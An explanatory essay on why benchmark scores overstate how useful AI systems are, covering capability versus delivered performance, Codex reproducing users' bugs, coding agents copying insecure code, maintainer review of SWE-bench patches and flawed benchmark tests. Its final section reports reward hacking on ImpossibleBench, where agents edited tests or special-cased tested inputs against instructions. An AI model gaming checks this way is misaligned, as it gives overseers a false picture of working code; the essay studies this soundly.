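# When a capable AI system does a task well for its users, and when it does not

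## What it means to be capable of a task and to do it well for someone

Developers mostly measure AI systems by testing them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a few hundred exam questions or repairs a set of faulty programs, and companies publish the share it gets right for buyers to compare. Users care whether the system leaves them better off, and a system can score well without doing so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, call this mismatch an "evaluation gap". They write that pre-release scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of what makes real tasks hard.

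This subject needs a few terms, and one example can illustrate them all. A tenant has moved out, her landlord has kept her deposit because of a stain on the carpet, and she asks a chatbot whether he is allowed to do that.

*Capability* is what a skilled tester can get a system to do on a task under favourable conditions: full information, a good prompt and several attempts. If a housing lawyer types in the dates, the lease and the inventory from the day the tenant moved in, and the chatbot then gets the law right in 95 disputes out of 100, its capability at this task is 95%. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 past deposit disputes with a point for each answer that agrees with the tribunal's ruling. *Elicitation* means bringing out a capability by rewording the prompt, adding tools such as a search engine, allowing more computation per answer or training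 the model further. Any capability figure depends on how much elicitation was done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with tests for dangerous capabilities, points out that some further improvement is always available, so no clear boundary marks how much elicitation is enough.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. The tribunal's ruling and the thumbs-up the tenant may click under the reply are both proxies. *Delivered performance* is how well the result she ends up with serves her own purpose, which is to get her money back. *Uplift* is her result with the chatbot minus the result she would have had without it. This is close to what *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls utility and says evaluators should measure.

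### From a score to a benefit

Five things have to go right between the chatbot's 95% and the tenant's bank account.

1. The system can do the task. Given everything relevant, it can work out who is entitled to the deposit.
2. It does the task on this request. The tenant asks once, in her own words, with no tester at hand to refine the prompt. (When a system has the ability and still produces something worse, some researchers speak of misalignment.)
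3. The user conveys what is needed. The inventory already listed the stain, but the tenant may not realise that this matters.
4. The user recognises and uses the answer. She may overlook a correct reply among eight paragraphs of caveats, or believe her landlord instead.
5. The result serves the user's purpose. A flawless letter is worth little if the deadline for a claim has passed.

A model can be able to do a task and still fail at it on a given request. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a model's accuracy, the chance that a single attempt is correct, from its capability, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the capability is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this is about 97%. A developer who counts the best of ten attempts therefore has about a 97%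 chance of seeing a correct answer, while a user who asks once has a 30% chance. The user could also ask ten times, but would then need to know which of the ten answers to believe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 tenants with a good claim turn to the chatbot. Its capability is 95%, so it could handle 950 of the disputes. It gets the law right on a single request in everyday wording in 80% of those, which leaves 760. The tenant supplies the decisive facts in 75% of the remaining cases (570), and 80% of those tenants understand the reply and act on it (456). If all of them recover their deposits, delivered performance is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.456, which is under half even though no step loses more than a quarter of the cases that reach it.

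Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is measured among the tenants who got through the earlier steps. If researchers instead measured every step separately across all 1,000 tenants, the product would be right only if failures at different steps were independent. They probably aren't, since the tenant who forgets to mention the inventory may well be the one who would have misread the reply. The number who get through could be anywhere from 300, if no tenant fails at more than one step, to 750, if the failures overlap as much as possible. Multiplying also counts every failure as final. In a real conversation, the chatbot can ask for the missing date and the tenant can try again. Some tenants also win after bad advice because they already knew their rights. The chain is therefore useful for finding where tenants are lost, but rather poor for predicting how many succeed.

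Whether 456 recovered deposits out of 1,000 is a benefit depends on how many of these tenants would have recovered theirs without the chatbot. If 300 would have, the uplift is 15.6 percentage points. If 500 would have, it is minus 4.4, and the chatbot has left tenants worse off on average. Nobody can observe the same tenant settling the same dispute both with and without the chatbot, so researchers compare groups. Self-selection can bias this comparison, because tenants who turn to a chatbot may have messier disputes. A *randomized trial* addresses this by assigning people or tasks by chance to work with or without the system. With enough people or tasks, the groups should be alike on average in everything except whether they have the system.

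How much an AI system appears to help people depends on what they can use without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as a comparison against a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. It is harder to improve on what a tenant can do with a search engine than on what they can do unaided.

### Level gap, rank order and reversal

Asking whether a capable system does a task well for its users runs three questions together. Is there a *level gap*, meaning that delivered performance is lower than capability for the same system? Is the *rank order* kept, so that the more capable of two systems is also the one that delivers more? And is there a *reversal*, where a more capable system delivers less than a less capable one? People often take evidence for a level gap as if it were evidence for a reversal. Three invented systems show why it isn't:

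| System | Capability (AI alone) | Delivered performance (user with AI) | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 46% | 49 points |
| B | 80% | 38% | 42 points |
| C | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Each system delivers to users half or less of what it is capable of, yet the benchmark still ranks the three correctly. Someone choosing between them could go by the benchmark alone and would rightly pick A, but the 95% would badly mislead someone deciding whether to rely on A at all. If A delivered 35% instead of 46%, the order of A and B would be reversed. If all three delivered 40%, they would tie, so the benchmark's order would be lost without any reversal, and a buyer might as well take the cheapest.

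The questions also require different evidence. One system is enough to show a level gap, if someone has tested it both alone and with users on the same task. Questions about rank order and reversal require at least two systems, used by comparable people.

Few studies have all the necessary conditions, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured AI alone, user alone and user with AI on the same 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a standard benchmark. The study randomly assigned each participant one of two models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and randomly chose which questions the participant had to answer without help. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them. When the models worked alone and could write out their answers, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher on average. With users,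 its lead shrank to 9 points when participants went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first attempted the question unaided.

On the mathematics questions, there was also a level gap for GPT-4o but not for Llama. People with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, while people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. GPT-4o was the stronger model, so there was more room for its users to score below it. Uplift was positive, as participants who had first answered by themselves corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

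Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 trials. In 36% of these, the chatbot had given the correct answer and the user had not taken it. In the rest, it had given no clear answer (43%) or a wrong one (21%). In 69% of the conversations, the user's opening request was not a near-exact rephrasing of the original question, and users often left out information that the problem needed. So users' failure to recognize a correct answer accounts for about a third of these failures, and their failure to convey the problem probably accounts for most of the others. But the participants were paid crowd workers answering someone else's exam questions. I expect people with problems of their own to care more about the answer, but they also have no finished question to copy from.

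### Construct validity and Goodhart's law

A test score is only indirect evidence of a capability. A capability is what social scientists call a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that constructs can't be measured directly, the way a person's height can. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The benchmark GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school word problems, gives a point for each exact match with the correct answer, and is taken to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". One way to check its construct validity is to see whether its scores correlate with those of other tests of mathematical reasoning, and less strongly with those of tests of something else.

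Many benchmark designers offer no such support. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Validity also depends on the claim being made from the results. The 500 deposit disputes might test tenancy law well but be weak evidence of how many tenants get their money back.

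According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure, even a valid one, stops measuring well once people start to aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, in response to central banks that had adopted monetary metrics as targets and then saw the link between those metrics and inflation break down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and adds that training a deep-learning model is, by definition, optimising a measure. The validity of a leaderboard score can also "wear off", according to *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), because developers who build for the score produce systems unlike those on which it was first checked. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the test questions leak into the training data.

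El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the mismatch between measure and goal is distributed, with the strong form more likely where extreme mismatches are more common. The weak form would widen a level gap, while the strong form is one way a reversal can happen.

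### The case for trusting capability

A system that cannot do a task will rarely help anyone else do it. In the deposit example, raising capability from 60% to 95% would raise the final result by more than half if the other steps stayed the same. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a more capable system helps its users more, and anyone who claims the opposite in a particular case should provide evidence.

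A sceptic can go further and argue that many reported gaps only reflect poor elicitation, and data from Chang and colleagues partly support this. When the models had to answer with a single letter, as various leaderboards require, their scores differed from the users' results by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could write freely. Users working with a model also correctly answered some questions that the model alone got right in fewer than 10% of trials. In nearly half of those conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer in response to the user's own prompts, so ordinary users were eliciting answers that the test rarely had.

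I think this matters a lot when comparing published numbers, since a gap caused by a badly run test is weak evidence about users. It matters less for the tenant. If a better prompt would have got her the right answer, the fix may be easy (the developer could instruct the chatbot to ask about the inventory before giving advice), but until someone makes it, she goes without the deposit. Better elicitation also helps little if she sees a correct answer but doesn't believe it or has already missed the deadline.

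## Code completion that copies the user's mistakes

Code-completion tools read the code written so far and suggest what comes next. That code often contains errors, so programmers bring their own mistakes to the tool, much as the tenant with the deposit dispute brings her misunderstandings to the chatbot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave an early measurement of how much such errors worsen the suggestions. The paper introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI language models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on public Python code from the hosting site GitHub. A version of Codex powered the completion tool GitHub Copilot.

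### The Codex experiment

To measure capability, the team wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes what a function should do and comes with unit tests, which run the function and check its output. Unit tests are a proxy too, since faulty code can pass them. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in a single attempt, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each.

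For the experiment on errors, the researchers wrote faulty solutions to 30 of the problems. They chose faults that programmers easily overlook, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. Code with these faults often runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. The researchers then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 HumanEval problems. Before each problem, they placed three other problems with correct solutions, three with faulty solutions, or nothing. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

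Larger models wrote correct code more often after both correct and faulty examples, but the difference between the two conditions grew with model size. The comment reduced the difference a little but did not eliminate it. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex did significantly worse than it did after correct ones.

The performance gap widened, but the ranking of the models did not change, since a programmer with a buggy file would still have got the most correct code from the largest model.

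Larger models can lose more percentage points than smaller ones without being more easily misled, because they start with higher success rates. If faulty examples reduced every model's success rate by a fifth, a model that solves 10% of problems would lose 2 points and one that solves 30% would lose 6. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes figures that allow models to be compared by both points lost and proportion lost. The researchers gave models the first lines of a correct HumanEval solution, either intact or with one operator reversed (a plus turned into a minus, for example), and asked for the rest. The last two columns below are calculated from their success rates.

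| Model | Intact first lines | One bug in first lines | Gap | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 42.3 points | 1.6% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 51.8 points | 5.6% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 40.6 points | 1.2% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 49.6 points | 2.0% |

In both families, the larger model has the wider gap but keeps a larger share of its successes. The same is true for a second set of problems, which Dinh and colleagues built from people's mistakes in programming contests.

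The losses are so large partly because the task is harder than the one Codex was given. The bug is inside the function that the model has to finish, and sometimes no natural continuation can make that function work. But each of these models did better when the researchers deleted the partial code and left only the problem description. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen then solved 9.3% of the problems, three times its rate with the bug. A programmer who had started the function and made one mistake would have got more from the tool by deleting the code. Adding a separate program to find and rewrite suspicious lines raised CodeGen's rate to about 25%, which is still less than half its rate with bug-free code.

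### Why better prediction can bring more bugs

Codex learned by next-token prediction. During training, the model receives part of a file and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of code). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that came next in the file more probable. The procedure doesn't check whether the code works, so where the original programmer made a mistake, it trains the model to predict that mistake.

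Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all files come from careful programmers, who get 5% of their functions wrong, and half from careless ones, who get 40% wrong. With no earlier code to go on, the next function has a 22.5% chance of being faulty. If the file starts with three faulty functions, it almost certainly comes from a careless programmer, and the chance rises to 40%. If it starts with three correct ones, the chance falls to 12%. A model that writes code by sampling from these predictions will produce faulty functions at the same rates, even if it could write every one correctly.

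A weaker model that cannot tell faulty functions from correct ones would predict 22.5% in all three situations. The gap therefore appears only as models get better at detecting bugs, which would explain why it grew with the size of Codex. The example also fits the shortfall that Chen and colleagues found when the prompt contained no examples. They expected the same mechanism to make models continue insecure code with insecure code, and biased code with biased code.

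### "Cannot" and "can but does not"

Chen and colleagues called their result misalignment. In their informal definition, a system is misaligned if people want it to do a task that it is "capable" of doing but "chooses" not to do. A system that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. The quotation marks are theirs, and their appendix replaces "chooses" with conditions that experiments can test.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even if that capacity is latent. It is enough to show that the model does the task when given a different prompt, or after fine-tuning (further training) on much less data than the original training used. Other techniques also count if they draw on abilities the model already has. It is also enough to show that the model can do another task that requires the first. The paper defines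 a model as misaligned if it gives the user B when the user would prefer A, although it can produce A and can tell situations where users want A from situations where they want B.

For Codex, A is correct code and B is buggy code. The same model wrote fewer bugs after correct examples, which is evidence that it could produce A. The evidence that it could tell when a user wants A rather than B is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

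Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts are so unlike the training data that the model cannot write good code after them. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" calls this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and the bugs in the prompts were of common kinds. A more direct test is to leave the bugs in the prompt and add an instruction or some light fine-tuning. If that restores the success rate, the model was able to cope with the bugs all along. The instruction in the Codex experiment restored a little of it, and the rest of the gap is compatible with either explanation.

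Under this definition, it is also harder to show that a model can't do a task than that it can. One successful prompt can show that it can, but no number of failures can rule it out, because there is no clear point at which we have tried enough ways to elicit the ability.

Fine-tuning soon provided stronger evidence, though for general written requests rather than buggy code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 models further on human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the original's prompt included a few worked examples. Better prompting therefore closed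 part of the gap, but further training improved the answers more without making the model larger.

If a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters can give the answers that raters prefer, the original GPT-3 probably doesn't fail to give them for lack of capacity. Assuming GPT-3 was the more capable model, the raters found the more capable model less helpful. But the two models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that making a model larger makes it less helpful. Raters' approval is also a proxy for helpfulness, and training on it has side effects.

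### Imitation in larger models

If larger models imitate flawed text more faithfully, they should do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* on a public contest to find such tasks, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They sort the causes into four groups, including *unwanted imitation*, where a model reproduces undesirable patterns from its training data. They put the Codex result in this group, even though larger Codex models wrote more correct code in absolute terms.

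Only one prize-winning task fell into the group, and it did show a reversal. Models had to judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements, for example: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The conclusion does follow, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and the training data probably includes their mistakes. In most model series, the smaller models scored near 100% and the larger ones near zero. However, the right answer to every question was "yes", so a small model with a bias towards "yes" could get full marks without any reasoning. The organisers withheld the contest's two higher prizes, in part because many entries had not sufficiently demonstrated real-world consequences.

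Some of these declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, declined on four, and rose throughout on one. The inference task was among the six, although the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on it. When the prompt included one example with the reasoning written out, PaLM models of all sizes got almost every inference right.

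Chen and colleagues inferred from their curves that the problem would probably persist, and might get worse, as models grew. The PaLM results make such extrapolation seem unreliable. McKenzie and colleagues consider unwanted imitation especially hard to predict, because larger models might learn when to rely on the prompt instead of habits from training, or might reproduce those habits more strongly.

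### Bug-prone code in 2025 and 2026

All of these models are now obsolete, and developers train current ones on much more than next-token prediction. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven later models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects. The researchers gave each model the code that preceded a faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the original bug and the programmers' fix. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 12.3% of these cases, compared with 29.9% for similar lines with no known bug. GPT-4o matched the fix in 27.7% of cases and the bug in 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers, also matched the two about equally often (13.9% and 11.9%).

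The researchers had cut the faulty line out of the prompt, so the models could not have copied it from there and were probably recalling it from training data. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which training data is less likely to contain. Correct and buggy completions were again about equally common, but the share of buggy completions that reproduced the old bug exactly fell from 83% to 21%. The lines where programmers made mistakes may also be harder to write. Because a single line cannot run by itself, the study scored completions by their similarity to the known lines, so it may have marked down working code that looked different.

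*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) follows the Codex experiment more closely. It studied coding agents, which are language models that can open files, edit them and run programs on their own. Each agent received the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether related existing code was secure. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure.

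The size of the effect depended on the task. In 96 tasks that called for a new web application, insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbours. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. That sample is small, and the researchers chose places where a serious memory bug was already known to be possible, so the larger figure probably overstates the effect on everyday work.

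Copying existing code also makes more sense for agents than it did for Codex, since programmers usually want new code to match the rest of a project. The agents copied more flaws when prompted to follow the existing style. Security warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it.

Sun and colleagues also tested what Chen and colleagues had to assume. When they asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Most of these failures therefore look like "can but does not", although asking for bugs hints that there may be one. In the remaining 30%, the agents may have been unable to detect the flaw. A programmer could catch many of these flaws by asking for this review before accepting the code, though this adds a step and perhaps some false alarms.

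## Code patches that pass the tests but not the reviewer

In established software projects, a programmer submits a *patch*, a set of edits, and a *maintainer*, one of the people who run the project, usually reviews it before deciding whether to merge it. The maintainer checks whether the patch fixes the problem, whether it breaks anything else, and whether other people can read and extend it. Benchmarks for coding agents use automated tests instead of a maintainer. Anyone who reads a score of 60% as "solves 60% of my problems" is assuming that the patches that pass the tests are the ones a maintainer would accept.

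### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests.

Suppose someone files an issue saying that a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The benchmark runs two sets of tests on the agent's patch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls them Fail-to-Pass and Pass-to-Pass. Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. For example, one might enter 29 February and check that the program keeps running. Pass-to-Pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix. These might check that ordinary dates still work. The agent gets credit only if every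 test in both sets passes. A patch that no maintainer would want, such as one that makes the program skip 29 February altogether, could pass tests like these.

Some of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair to the agents, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

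### What maintainers made of the patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with reviewers' judgments. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues, and the models' test scores on these 95 were close to their scores on the whole benchmark.

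The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a patch, though METR says they may sometimes have guessed. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes and gave a main reason. They could not run their project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which favoured the agents. In the main comparison, METR assumes that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the benchmark's tests.

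Reviewers differ in taste and sometimes reject good work. To measure how often, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

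After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and would have had a patch merged on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to roughly 34% by dividing by 0.68. METR says that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would fail review, even after allowing for the reviewers' strictness.

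The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would still leave a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are now part of their projects. If so, the 68% baseline is too high and the agents' adjusted scores are too low.

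The maintainers' strictness about details can't explain the gap either. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to something they would merge. The average human patch scored 90%, and about 85% of human patches scored 80% or more. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why the maintainers said no

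A maintainer could reject a patch because its code was poor (long-winded, for example, or inconsistent with the project's conventions), because it broke other code, or because it did not fix the issue properly. Complaints about quality depend partly on local custom, but a patch that leaves the bug in place fails by anyone's standard. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for this last reason.

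The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and had functional faults. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more patches accepted than its predecessor, but it produced working patches of poor quality for many issues on which its predecessor had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than Anthropic's models.

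This also affects the rank order. METR converted both verdicts into a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
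| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place on one to joint last on the other. METR warns that these horizons are unstable, because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length and the estimates have to extrapolate beyond the data. The large drop in the horizons is much more certain than the order of the models in the middle.

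Five models are too few to settle whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level and not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn issues alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores, though again with a wide margin of error.

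METR does not claim that the agents were fundamentally incapable of passing review. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better prompting might remove many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study is a year old. A rejected patch can still be useful to a maintainer who finishes it. However, METR notes that its finding makes the developer slowdown it measured in an early-2025 trial slightly less surprising.

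### Correct patches that fail the tests

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only one particular implementation can pass. One problem involves adding support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one human patch fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and the benchmark tests for all three even though the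 issue given to the agent describes only one.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used AI agents and a final human check and found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

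The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had nonetheless reached 80.3%. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so agents must have passed a good number of them. Lax tests account for some of these passes, and lucky guesses may account for others. Models may also have memorized some solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that their training data included this material.

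METR and OpenAI can both be right, because tests can both pass bad patches and fail good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 patches pass the tests. A maintainer would reject 25 of those and accept 5 of the 40 that failed. The benchmark score is then 60%, but only 40% of the patches are usable. The errors partly cancel, so the score is off by 20 points even though the tests give the wrong result for 30 patches.

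METR and OpenAI also examined different samples. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, which include any bad patches the tests missed. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are bound to be common among these. It found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the full 500 if all the others are sound, which is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

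METR checked 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one of these issues. But the patches were not a random sample, and METR was counting wrongly rejected patches rather than flawed problems. A problem can have an unfair test even when the rejection is correct, because the agent's patch may also be bad. Allowing for wrongly rejected patches at the rate found in this small check made little difference to METR's main result.

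Unfair tests matter most for the strongest models. If the tests for 16 problems in 100 fail every correct patch, those problems make up about a third of the failures of a model that scores 50%, and four fifths of the failures of one that scores 80%. A model that scores above 80% can improve little except by guessing or remembering what the tests require. So a benchmark score can exaggerate how useful coding agents are and also make the best ones look more alike than they are.

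### Shorter requests

Real requests also usually give the agent less information than benchmark issues do. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, or the problem and a stray detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little. The rest also included information such as steps to reproduce a bug or a description of what the program should do.

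The researchers used a language model to shorten 381 of the benchmark's problem descriptions and match the usual length and tone of the real requests. They left the code and tests unchanged. Seven models then attempted each version three times.

| Model | Original issue | Realistic request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
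| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. The rank order changed only in that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Its lead over Qwen3.7 Plus is half a point, which is less than either model's results varied between runs. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the scores in their table give a shift of 1.5. The swap could still matter to a buyer, since Qwen3.7 Plus cost about two and a half times as much per task. Models with similar scores can evidently change places, but the strongest and weakest models kept theirs.

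Further tests with four of the models showed which information was missing. Rewording an issue casually without removing anything made no consistent difference. Removing the steps to reproduce a bug, details of the user's set-up and other extras lowered scores by 1.8 points on average. Also removing the description of what the program should do lowered them by another 8.0. For feature requests, the reason for wanting the feature added 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models. Developers supplied one of these two pieces of information in just 5% of the real requests.

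They left out the fact that mattered because they did not know which one it was. An agent could ask, but the experiment did not allow it to. The tests may also exaggerate the loss. If a request doesn't specify what should happen on 29 February, an agent can make a sensible choice that satisfies the person who asked and still fail a test that expects something else. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, so the drop may be larger or smaller for those.

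### Passing the tests without doing the work

The agents in these studies may have tried to solve the problem and fallen short. An agent can also pass the tests by exploiting a weakness in them instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because developers often train agents by rewarding high scores, and an exploit earns the same reward as a real solution.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark on which an honest agent should score zero. They took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. If the task is to double a number, for instance, a test might require that 2 becomes 5. An agent could therefore pass only by violating the written task. The agents could see and edit the tests. They were told to follow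 the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one wrong expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected value. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested case differently from every other case.

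How often the agents cheated depended heavily on how they were set up. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on similar SWE-bench problems they cut it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agents hand the SWE-bench problems back to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on ordinary problems.

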